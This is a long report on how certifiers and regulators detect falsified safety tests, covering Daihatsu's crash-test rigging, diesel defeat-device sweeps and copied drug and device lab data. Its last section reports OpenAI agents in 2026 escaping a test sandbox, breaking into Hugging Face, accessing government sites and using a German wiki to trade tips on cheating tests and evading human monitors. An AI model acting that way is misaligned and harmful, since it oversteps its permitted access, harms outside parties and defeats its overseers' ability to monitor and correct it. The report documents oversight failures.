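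An informant might also delay reporting so that the fraud, and the eventual fine, can grow. The requirement that information be new discourages this, because a colleague could report it first. Neither man seems to have waited for that reason. Kim went to NHTSA within about a year and a half of joining the recall team, and Thakur wrote to regulators four months after he resigned. The authorities caused most of the delay, and a late reward is little help to an informant who can't pay the rent in the meantime. Thakur, who had given up his job and hired guards for his home, waited nearly eight years for his money, and Kim waited five.

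Companies complain that rewards encourage staff to go to the government before telling their managers. NHTSA's program requires informants to use an internal reporting system if the company has one that protects them from retaliation. It makes exceptions for people who reasonably expect retaliation anyway or believe the company already knows. Hyundai also asked for a waiting period so that a manufacturer could assess the problem first. NHTSA answered that a company can fix a defect just as quickly when the agency knows about it.

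Hyundai's proposal would give the people responsible for a fraud time to prepare, though it would make sense for an honest mistake. Kim and Thakur had both raised their concerns inside their companies anyway, and Ranbaxy's board had heard the evidence about nine months before the FDA did.

### Frauds that no program covers

Reward programs pay insiders out of money recovered from the company, and deceiving a certifier doesn't always lead to a recovery. The worst figures that Thakur's team found were for Brazil, but American taxpayers hadn't bought those drugs, so if Ranbaxy had cheated only the Brazilian regulator, Thakur would have had no claim under the False Claims Act.

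The rules can exclude even very large penalties. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars in the United States, but not for breaking the vehicle safety law, and NHTSA pays rewards only from penalties under that law. Private drivers bought most of the cars, so an engineer who had reported the software in 2010 would have had no obvious claim under the False Claims Act either. Prosecutors charged GM under general criminal laws, including the wire fraud law, so under NHTSA's 2024 rule an employee who had exposed the ignition switch would have received no share of the money GM forfeited. Lawyers for informants warned NHTSA that people would be less willing to report if their reward depended on which law prosecutors chose.

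The Securities and Exchange Commission has its own program, which can pay when a company has also misled investors. This covers some of the gap, but the reward then depends on what the company told investors, not on how dangerous the product was.

Private certifiers have even less to offer insiders. An Arconic employee could have sent the failed fire tests to the British Board of Agrément, but the Board had no power to fine Arconic, so it would have had no fine to share with the employee.

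## Daihatsu and the retesting of whole industries

In April 2023 somebody reported that Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, had altered the doors of cars it used in crash tests of four models. By the summer of 2024 Daihatsu had admitted problems with dozens more models, and Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had told the Japanese government that they had also broken the rules in approval tests.

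After one company is exposed, a retesting sweep of its industry, through new tests or record checks, gives some idea of how much cheating certifiers had missed. In Japan's sweep, the transport ministry mostly asked companies to examine their own records. After Volkswagen confessed in 2015 to using the software that caused the West Virginia team's readings, American, British and German authorities instead tested other makers' diesels.

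### From four models to 64

On 28 April 2023 Daihatsu (2023) admitted that it had improperly modified the front door linings in side-impact tests of four models. Two of the models were already on sale, and customers had bought 88,123 of them, mostly Toyota Yaris Ativs. Daihatsu said the cars had since passed its own retests with the proper parts.

Daihatsu's statement described the tip as internal, but the independent committee it appointed in May found that the tip had gone to an outside body (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023, *調査報告書（概要版）*, the summary of the committee's findings). Employees had used the company's own reporting system 1,968 times since 2011, but the committee found no message that pointed to the rigged tests. Employees had some reason to distrust the system, because in 2022 Daihatsu handed about 60% of the cases it investigated to the department where the problem had arisen.

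Daihatsu found the second problem itself while checking its certification work, according to Toyota's *Notice of Wrongdoing by Daihatsu in Collision Tests* (2023). It concerned a test where the side of the car hits a pole, and it affected hybrid versions of the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize. Toyota stopped selling the Raize hybrid on 19 May, after 56,111 sales.

The committee interviewed 147 people, searched the electronic files of 37, and got survey answers from more than 3,600. In December it reported another 174 irregularities in 25 categories of test. They affected 64 models and three engines, including many Daihatsu no longer made, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The irregularities dated back to 1989 and became more frequent from 2014. Daihatsu stopped shipping every model it had in production.

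The first known suspicion and the proof both date from April 2023, 34 years after the earliest irregularity. The ministry issued its first formal order to correct the violations in January 2024.

### Notches, timers and borrowed data

When a side airbag inflates, it can break the door's plastic lining and leave a sharp edge next to the passenger. Daihatsu's testers cut into the back of the lining so that it would break without leaving a sharp edge, but the cars sold to customers had no such cuts. The testers feared that a failed test would seriously delay the car's development and sale.

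Daihatsu also used a trick to fire the airbags in some crash tests. In a real crash, a sensor detects the impact and a control unit must fire the airbags in time. For several models tested in 2014 and 2015, engineers had not yet finished the control unit, so the testers fired the airbags with a timer. Such a test shows how well an airbag protects a dummy if it inflates at the right moment, but it can't show whether the car would inflate it then.

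In the pole test, Daihatsu had to submit results for both sides of the car. It ran the passenger-side test in July 2021 with an official examiner present. It should then have tested the driver's side in-house, but it had neither the time nor a spare car, so it submitted results from an in-house passenger-side test as driver's-side results.

An examiner's presence did not always prevent deception. At a frontal crash test in November 1998, Daihatsu's staff had readings from a rehearsal ready in the measuring system. After the crash, they substituted these for the real readings of the forces on the passenger dummy's head and gave the result to the examiner. The truck had no airbags, and the staff worried that the dummy's head might hit something in the cabin and produce a failing reading.

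Some of the false entries gave the car no advantage. In a pedestrian-injury test of the Copen sports car, the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the test harder. The car passed, but the tester recorded a lower speed to avoid having to explain the real one.

Kaiami and colleagues described the crash-test department as a "black box" in which nobody would notice cheating. Since 2013, the department had run many of the crash tests, written the reports from the raw data, and filled in the certification forms. Nobody outside it compared the forms with the reports, and managers knew too little about the tests to ask good questions.

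The committee blamed Daihatsu's executives for pushing very short development times without considering that staff might cheat to meet them. With very few exceptions, it found no sign that managers had ordered or tolerated the cheating. Its task was to explain what had gone wrong at Daihatsu, not why the ministry had missed the cheating for three decades. One of the committee's three members had once headed a vehicle safety department at the ministry.

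The ministry (MLIT) sent inspectors to Daihatsu the day after the committee reported. They confirmed the 142 irregularities that affected the Japanese market and found 14 more, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024). In nine of the new cases Daihatsu had improperly modified the test car, and in five it had used the wrong equipment. MLIT revoked the approvals of three small trucks because of the airbag timers.

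It then checked the cars themselves. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024) records that 42 of 45 models met the standards. The other three, the same trucks that had lost their approvals, failed a test for fuel leaks after a rear collision. In December Daihatsu had identified only one possible breach, in a different car whose doors might not unlock after a crash. TÜV Rheinland Japan, the Japanese arm of the company that certified PIP's implants, had endorsed Daihatsu's other checks. Daihatsu was right that most of its falsified tests had not hidden an unsafe car, but its own review missed the three trucks.

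### Eighty-five companies check their records

Early in 2024 the ministry told 85 companies that held approvals for vehicles or parts to investigate themselves and report the results. By early June, 68 had done so, according to China Daily's *Japan reels after car safety testing scandal*. Five of them reported irregularities in 38 models, covering more than five million vehicles. MLIT's *自動車の型式指定に係る不正行為の防止に向けた検討会 とりまとめ* (2024), the report of an expert panel on the scandal, gives examples of such irregularities.

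| Company | Models it reported | One of the irregularities |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | 22 | False entries in noise test reports |
| Toyota | 7 | Airbags fired by a timer in a crash test |
| Mazda | 5 | Rewritten engine software in a power test |
| Yamaha | 3 | Noise tests under the wrong conditions |
| Suzuki | 1 | False entries in brake test reports |

On 5 July Toyota told the ministry that it had found nothing further. Inspectors then found irregularities in seven more Toyota models, four of them still in production. In one test Toyota had used a different steering wheel from the one it was supposed to test, and replaced the photograph in the report. In another it had crash-tested a car with a door part that differed from the production version, much as Daihatsu had. Toyota may not have lied in July. Its records of test cars and test conditions were poor, so its own investigators could have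 missed what the inspectors found. The panel mentions no such later findings at the other four companies.

The ministry had asked such questions before. After Mitsubishi admitted falsifying its fuel-economy data in 2016, the ministry asked other carmakers about the same practice, and Suzuki admitted measuring running resistance by an improper method. In 2017 Nissan turned out to have let unqualified staff do final inspections of new cars. The ministry again asked other carmakers, and Subaru and Suzuki eventually reported the same problem. Daihatsu was rigging crash tests throughout this period, but each inquiry covered only the kind of misconduct that had just come to light, so Daihatsu could answer truthfully without disclosing the rigged tests.

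Managers in the 2017 cases also hid evidence from auditors, as PIP had. They sent the unqualified staff off the inspection line on the days when government auditors came. The ministry responded by making its audits unannounced.

In December 2024 the panel recommended that the government also take cars from the production line and test them, more often at companies with weak internal controls. It pointed out that American and European authorities were already checking cars after approval.

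### Diesels on unfamiliar driving cycles

In September 2015, the EPA warned carmakers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), about extra tests that could use any driving cycle resembling normal use. The letter did not specify the cycles, so an engineer could not program a car to recognise them.

The American screening did find more offenders. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle similar claims.

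Britain's approval agency first asked every carmaker outside the Volkswagen Group to which it had granted emissions approvals whether it had used prohibited defeat devices, and all said they had not. Engineers then tested 37 diesel models, taken from hire fleets so that the makers could not prepare them, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016).

The testers first ran the standard European laboratory test, which starts with a cold engine. Then they changed it so that software might not recognise it. They started with a warm engine, ran the test twice in a row, and moved the fast section from the end to the beginning. On a test track they repeated the schedule with a portable analyser on board, once at the normal speeds and once 10% faster. Finally, they drove each car on public roads for about an hour and a half.

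The engineers also tried the method on a Skoda, from the Volkswagen Group, that they already knew contained the cheating software. Its emissions were fairly low in the normal test and much higher when the fast section came first. None of the 33 models from outside the Volkswagen Group reacted this way. Without the Skoda result, that might have meant only that the tests were too weak.

All 37 models nevertheless emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than the laboratory limits allowed. Cars built to the newer European standard averaged 500 milligrams per kilometre against a limit of 80, and those built to the older one averaged 1,135 against a limit of 180. This was not in itself illegal, since the limits applied only to the laboratory test.

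Temperature explained part of the gap. Diesel engines feed some of their exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. Manufacturers said that moisture and soot could clog the system in cool air, so they had programmed it to recirculate less exhaust in those conditions. The official test took place at 20 to 30°C, whereas the average temperature in Britain is about 9°C.

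European law, like American law, banned defeat devices except those needed to protect the engine. Carmakers had to declare such devices in America but not in Europe. The British investigators accepted evidence that engines would be harmed without the temperature controls, and Autocar's *UK government confirms VW as only car maker to use emissions cheat* reported that all the cars from outside the Volkswagen Group were legal. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) objected that the industry was relying on an extreme interpretation of the exception. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2022, ruling that the exception could not cover a control that would have to operate for most of the year.

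Germany was more sceptical. Its vehicle authority, the KBA, measured emissions from more than 50 vehicles, according to its *Diesel Emission Subject*. In 22 of 53 cars, investigators found high nitrogen oxide levels that the makers had not adequately explained, according to a Die Welt article reposted in translation as *KBA report to exhaust scandal* (2016). Volkswagen, Audi, Porsche, Mercedes and Opel were to recall about 630,000 cars. Die Welt called this a request, while Auto Express' *German car brands to recall 630k diesel models over dieselgate emissions report* called it an order. The German government did not at that point accuse the makers outside the Volkswagen Group of using illegal defeat devices.

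Members of the German parliament then asked why the approval authority had not used varied tests before, according to the Bundestag's *Offene Fragen nach dem Bericht der Untersuchungskommission „Volkswagen“*. The question was fair, because reversing the order of a laboratory test requires no new equipment.

### How common the cheating was

Five of the 68 Japanese companies that had answered by June 2024, about 7%, reported irregularities, but the 68 included parts makers as well as vehicle makers. Since 2016, all eight of Japan's main passenger-car makers have admitted breaking approval or inspection rules. Some breaches were much worse than others, and the ministry's tests of the Daihatsu models suggest that unsafe cars were far less common than false paperwork. Still, before 2016, anyone who looked only at the exposed cases would have greatly underestimated how often Japanese carmakers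 broke the rules.

The number of manufacturers that cheated in the diesel sweeps depends on the definition of cheating. Volkswagen was the only one in the British sample whose software recognised the test. Many more used emission controls that work fully only at about the temperature of the test laboratory, and the authorities disagreed about how many of them had a good excuse.

Asking companies to confess can uncover false records that no test of the product could reveal, such as the speed in the Copen's report, and can cover cars that went out of production long ago. Companies have some reason to answer honestly, because Japan increased the penalties for false reports to the ministry in 2017. But a company can interpret the question narrowly. For example, a British carmaker that thought its temperature controls fell under the exception to the ban on defeat devices could sincerely promise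 that it used no prohibited device.

Testing doesn't rely on the company's honesty, but it finds only deception that shows up under the chosen conditions. Reversing the laboratory test exposed the Skoda's software, but it could not expose a control that responded to cold air, because the laboratory was still warm. Similarly, the production-line tests that the Japanese panel recommended might have caught the trucks that leaked fuel, but they would probably have missed the altered door linings that started the investigation, since Daihatsu's cars passed its retests with ordinary linings. To find the alteration, someone would have had to compare the door in the original test with the one on sale, and the people best placed to do that worked in Daihatsu's crash-test department.

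## Falsified test data that regulators found themselves

In Daihatsu's case, nobody outside the crash-test department compared the certification forms with the raw results. Drug regulators do sometimes ask for raw results, and a few have recognised false ones. In 2004, WHO inspectors spotted the identical patient results at Vimta, Ranbaxy's contractor. Inspectors have since caught several other laboratories in a similar way. These cases are the best evidence that certifiers can discover deliberate deception themselves, although an informant helped in the best-known one.

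### Copied heart traces

GVK Biosciences, a contract laboratory in Hyderabad, India, ran bioequivalence studies for generic drug makers. Healthy volunteers took the generic and the original drug at different times and gave blood samples after each. The laboratory also recorded their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram (ECG) to check that they were well enough to go home.

In May 2014 inspectors from ANSM, the French medicines agency, examined nine of these studies and found falsified ECGs in every one. DW's *EU health agency questions Indian company's research* (2014) reports that GVK was accused of using one person's trace for several volunteers. Outsourcing-Pharma's *'Unjustified' ban of GVK-tested drugs has damaged India, says Pharmexcil* (2015) reports that the inspectors thought at least ten employees were involved. Such copying is easy to see when the traces are compared side by side,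 because even two recordings of the same heart differ slightly.

Dinesh Thakur, the Ranbaxy informant, obtained the French inspection reports and described them in The Wire's *There's No Romance in this Story of Fudged Clinical Trials*. Before regulators found the falsified data, they had received a tip about a different matter. In May 2012 a former GVK employee anonymously emailed several regulators, alleging that GVK had replaced the blood results of 14 volunteers in a study of felodipine, a blood pressure drug, because the study would otherwise have failed. GVK found the sender's name in the properties of an attached PDF and went to the police.

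The French, Austrian and American agencies and the WHO inspected GVK together that June. *Bioequivalence Trials under Scrutiny* (Hattemer-Apostel, 2022) reports that ANSM found the allegation highly credible but could not document it, and saw no similar pattern in 17 other GVK studies it had on file. ANSM could not take the matter further because the felodipine study was for the American market, but it advised reviewers to check GVK's data with "the utmost vigilance". The inspectors who returned in 2014 therefore had a reason to distrust the laboratory, but they seem to have found the copied heart traces without help.

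The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug reviews for the EU, then reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. About 300 had enough evidence from other studies to stay on the market. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* records that the agency recommended suspending around 700 and the European Commission made this binding in July 2015. Each strength of a tablet counts separately, so the 700 covered only a few dozen active ingredients. Countries could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no alternative.

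GVK called the decision disproportionate. Its chief executive, Mani Kantipudi, told DW that the ECGs only checked the volunteers' health and had nothing to do with how the body absorbed the drug. This is true, and EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. But employees who would fake an easy safety check for years might also have faked the blood results, as the informant had said they did. The burden of proof was on the drug makers, who could no longer use GVK's studies to show that their products matched the originals.

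The FDA had recently found no cause for concern at the same site, according to FDAnews' *FDA Inspection Gave Beleaguered GVK Bio Plant Clean Bill of Health* (2014). An Indian export council pointed out that two British inspectors had audited GVK at the same time as the French and had not reported the ECGs. The council took this as a sign that the French were wrong, but the other inspectors may not have compared the traces.

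In October 2014, WHO inspectors at Quest Life Sciences in Chennai found that almost 70% of the ECGs taken before one study were duplicates, and that the same trace had been used for as many as nine volunteers. The FDA inspected Quest on the same five days and listed objections to consent forms, storage temperatures and a centrifuge, but not to the ECGs.

In March 2015 German and Dutch inspectors found that a single ECG printout had been used for two volunteers at a third company, Alkem. Hattemer-Apostel describes this as a routine inspection, so it is a better example than GVK of a regulator finding false data without a tip. The case was also much smaller, and led EMA to recommend suspending one medicine.

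### Blood results that changed halfway

The manipulation that GVK's informant described leaves traces in the data. A generic drug passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its blood levels to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. Suppose the generic produces levels 30% higher, a ratio of 1.3. After analysing half the volunteers' samples, the laboratory can see that the study is failing. If it then swaps the generic and original samples for the remaining volunteers, each of them shows a ratio of 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The calculation uses the geometric mean, which for 1.3 and 0.77 is 1, so the two drugs appear to match perfectly.

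However, the first half of the volunteers will have ratios above 1 and the second half below 1. FDA inspectors found this pattern in a study of 24 people when they visited Panexcell, a laboratory in Navi Mumbai, in November 2019. They asked the company to analyse volunteers 1–12 and 13–24 separately. The two groups gave distinctly different results, which the company could not explain.

A laboratory can also replace a volunteer's samples with those of somebody whose results suit it better. Two volunteers then have almost the same curve of blood levels over time, which an inspector can see by plotting one over the other. Austrian and German inspectors had found such pairs at Panexcell a month before the FDA. In the study they examined, the confidence interval exceeded the 125% limit after the first 32 volunteers, and came within it only after the laboratory analysed the suspicious samples.

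The table, which comes mainly from Hattemer-Apostel, shows how often regulators had already visited laboratories where they later found these patterns.

| Laboratory | Inspections that exposed the problem | Earlier inspections | Medicines EMA recommended suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semler | WHO and FDA, 2015 | WHO in 2010, 2011 and 2013; FDA in 2013 and 2014 | Almost 300 |
| Panexcell | Austria and Germany, then FDA, 2019 | WHO in 2018 | 6 |
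| Synchron | FDA, 2019 | EU countries in 2005 and 2009; WHO in 2010 and 2018 | About 100 |
| Synapse | Spain, 2020 and 2022 | Several EU countries, Britain and the FDA | Most of more than 400 |

EU inspectors twice found manipulated data at Synchron, but each time they rejected the affected studies and treated the problem as isolated, according to EMA's *Assessment report* (2022). The FDA analysed data from many of the laboratory's studies, both before and after its 2019 visit, and found the same anomalies recurring.

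Hattemer-Apostel, who has carried out more than 750 audits, thinks that a routine audit will miss switched samples unless the auditor knows what to look for and can get into the laboratory's computers. When Semler sued the FDA for $50 million, it similarly suggested in its complaint that the inspectors had arrived with a clear idea of what they wanted to find. A court dismissed the case in 2018.

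The method still worked several years after GVK, at Synapse Labs in Pune. Spanish inspectors examined the laboratory remotely and found overlapping blood curves in more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, according to EMA's *Assessment report* (2024). EMA did not call this fraud, but the laboratory could not rule out that somebody had deliberately misrepresented the data. ECA Academy's *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection* reports that more than 400 medicines were under review, and most of them lacked other adequate evidence.

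Some of the suspect studies took place after the GVK suspensions, so the earlier case evidently did not deter everyone. The first Spanish inspection was in November 2020, but the Commission did not issue its binding decision until 24 May 2024 (EMA's *Synapse* gives the later dates). Countries could postpone a suspension for up to two more years if patients needed the medicine.

The companies whose medicines depended on Synapse had monitored the studies on site and seen no problem with the data. After the Spanish findings, some of them ran software that looks for overlapping curves, and it flagged only two studies. They also argued that volunteers of the same race, or from the same family, might absorb a drug in similar ways. EMA answered that this could not produce exactly the same blood levels hour after hour.

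EMA also refused to accept the software results, because it no longer trusted any of Synapse's data. This was sensible, but a company with an honest Synapse study could then prove it only with other evidence, usually a new study.

### Test results from another customer's file

The FDA's recent cases against medical-device laboratories depended on comparing different companies' applications. Before selling a new device in the United States, a manufacturer often hires an outside laboratory to test whether the device's materials are safe. The laboratory might inject an extract of the materials into mice to see whether it poisons them, or into rabbits to see whether it gives them a fever. The manufacturer then sends the report to the FDA.

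In February 2024 the FDA warned of an "alarming" rise in test data that laboratories had invented or copied from other applications. MedTech Dive reported that the agency began inspecting Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin, China, the next week and moved on to a second Chinese laboratory, SDWH, the day that inspection ended. That September the FDA sent both laboratories warning letters over poor oversight and the treatment of animals. In December it sent Mid-Link a further letter, this time about suspicious test reports, and RAPS (2025) reported in March that the FDA had published the correspondence.

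FDA concluded that each laboratory had several times copied the results of another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. FDA's *Notification of Data Integrity* says that the agency reached this conclusion about SDWH "based on data analysis". The suspicious reports in the applications seem to have led to the inspections, and there is no known tip.

Identical data in two reports is strong evidence of copying because honest studies are very unlikely to match by chance. Suppose a report lists the weights of ten mice, and each weight is equally likely to be any of 20 values. The chance that two honest studies match on all ten is 1 in 20^10, or about one in ten trillion. Even if the FDA compared every pair among 10,000 such reports, about 50 million pairs, the chance of even one accidental match would be only about 1 in 200,000.

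A manufacturer can't make this comparison because it has only its own report. The copied figures may be in the file of a competitor that hired the same laboratory, and each company's file is confidential. Apart from the FDA, only the laboratory is likely to have both. The FDA nevertheless tells manufacturers that they are responsible for all the data they submit. Manufacturers can visit a laboratory and ask for its original records, but they can't be expected to recognise data from mice tested for another company.

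Comparing files detects only copied data, so it would miss a laboratory that invented new numbers for each customer. The FDA also looks for implausible numbers, and its letters objected to results that were "highly improbable", according to Knobbe Martens' *FDA Accuses Third-Party Testing Labs of Falsifying Data*. But a forger who knew how much mice normally vary could probably pass both checks.

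The FDA rejected all data from both laboratories until they fixed the problems, as its *Notifications on Data Integrity* explains for Mid-Link. Manufacturers that relied on those tests could not get approval, even if their own reports were genuine. This is hard on honest customers but gives them a strong reason to choose a laboratory carefully.

### Truck engines on the highway

In 1998, the EPA caught seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo. According to the agency, they had sold 1.3 million engines that passed the official test but turned off their emission controls on the highway, where they emitted up to three times the standard level of nitrogen oxides.

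The official test imitated stop-and-go driving in town. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that at highway speeds the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. In Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*, Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, said the engine's computer used timing, speed and temperature to detect conditions that resembled the test.

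It is less clear what first made the EPA suspicious. Transport Topics' *"EPA Betrayed Us"* reported that the makers denied breaking the law and said the agency had known about their designs. If they were right, the EPA had changed its mind about a practice it used to tolerate, which makes the case a weaker example of detection. There is no known tip from a competitor, perhaps because the accused companies made about 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the country.

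The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, which the Justice Department called the largest in environmental enforcement history. They also had to meet the 2004 emission limits 15 months early and spend $109 million on environmental projects.

The settlement may have helped pay for the mobile instruments that the West Virginia engineers were developing for trucks at about that time, but the matching dates are weak evidence of this.

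### Could a private certifier do the same?

The drug and device regulators could see individual results as well as averages, and could compare many studies from the same laboratory. They also made comparisons the laboratories apparently had not prepared for. The truck case depended less on paperwork, because the deception showed only when an engine ran outside the official test. But in every case the regulator could keep products off the market, or take them off, without first proving in court that someone had lied.

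A European notified body has some of these advantages, but it sees only its own clients' files. A laboratory could therefore use the same mouse weights in reports it sells to two manufacturers without any one reviewer seeing both. A shared database of test results would fix this if manufacturers agreed to it or the law required it.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a notified body or similar private certifier discovering falsified data in this way. Some may have done so quietly, since a private body that refuses a certificate has little reason to publicise it. But TÜV had access to PIP's purchasing records for years without exposing the company's use of unapproved gel, and the drug companies' monitors found nothing wrong at Synapse.

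The closest example is UL, which used its private benchmark to catch Huawei cheating in phone tests. But phones did not need UL's approval to go on sale, so UL, unlike a notified body, did not have to decide whether to refuse a paying client a certificate.

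## Undisclosed incidents and disputed claims at AI companies

No organization certifies the most capable AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decide for themselves when a model is ready for release, and they mostly control what the public learns about its failures. In the cases below, companies withheld information or critics disputed what the companies had said. Nobody has proved that any of these companies defrauded a certifier, and for most AI incidents it is unclear whether a company has any duty to disclose what happened.

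### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. During the test, AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for material that would help them with the test.

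Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI software that separates real threats from routine security alerts. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and also told law enforcement. The company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model the system used.

In a later technical report, OpenAI gave its own dates for what its staff had noticed.

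| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the security tests but advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
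| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and tells Hugging Face |
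| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its part |

OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had, but this is weak evidence of concealment. Critics often point to this order of events, including Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers. According to these dates, OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own only on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. Its enquiry as a worried customer on 17 July also suggests that it did not yet know.

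The earlier warnings are more damaging to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July its incident-response leaders did not know the board existed or understand what it meant. Information about MCAS similarly did not spread within the FAA. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

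Luck also played some part in the discovery. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own servers, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice. Hugging Face's investigation might have led to OpenAI anyway, because it had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, cites a July Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before the company noticed. According to dates OpenAI gave later, its agents reached the internet on 8 July, 11 days before the alert.

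Nearly all of this chronology comes from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. According to Fortune (2026), however, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all three early warnings and the days when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. A review of the models' behaviour in that period therefore could not settle what OpenAI's staff had known and when.

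The reviewers also had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

### The German wiki

From May 2026, other OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. The agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site, which had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

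The site's moderator was probably the first outsider to notice, and began deleting the pages in June. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, another researcher, found the remaining traces while searching the internet for agents acting without permission. They and two colleagues rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI had described a similar message board at a security conference on 5 August, which may have helped the researchers recognise this one.

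The researchers gave their report to two Reuters journalists, Seetharaman and Satter, who published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September. The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. They worked faster than people can and concentrated on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. About half of them had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, though anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies rent them too. The site's logs also recorded repeated visits by OpenAI employees, and the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with the company. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the article appeared.

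Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the agents' use of the site for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. The visits also suggest that OpenAI had known for some time. The agents used the site for about two months, so if OpenAI's staff stopped them, someone at the company knew by around July. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

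OpenAI has offered several explanations for not disclosing the German activity. Before publication, a spokesperson said that the company could not respond properly to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it. The spokesperson added that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident. This explains why that report left it out, but not why OpenAI published nothing else about it. After confirming the German incident, OpenAI argued that it resembled others the company had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish a framework within weeks.

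The claim that the two incidents were alike is partly right, because the public already knew that OpenAI's agents had set up a hidden message board. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the German case suggested such behaviour might not be limited to such tests. If so, outsiders learned something important from the German case that they could not have learned from the Hugging Face incident.

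The stronger complaint is that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Refusing to answer is different from lying, and the letter was not a subpoena, but OpenAI cannot easily say that nobody had asked.

Reuters also reported, citing four people, that some OpenAI staff, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter.

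No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, though European rules may have. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from the company but would not say when it had received it. OpenAI might have filed the report while still keeping the incident from the public, or only after Reuters called.

### From a few wikis to government websites

Within hours of the report's release, an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had joined the search, and volunteers kept finding new sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters soon counted at least ten more. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

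On 25 September OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that the sites belonged to the education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the incidents took place without the company's knowledge. The agents had accessed some of the sites' data (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026)). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was conducting an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet during training and testing (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026)). He admitted that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

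About a week later OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to unwanted activity by its agents. One incident involved the Australian government, which OpenAI's agents had targeted once before.

The volunteers probably couldn't have found most of these, because they were looking for messages that agents had left on public pages. An agent that only reads a website or tries to log in leaves its traces in private records. OpenAI has logs of what its agents did, so its review resembles the record checks that the Japanese transport ministry asked carmakers to do after the Daihatsu scandal. The 100 alerts suggest that OpenAI took the review seriously, but only OpenAI can tell whether the list is complete.

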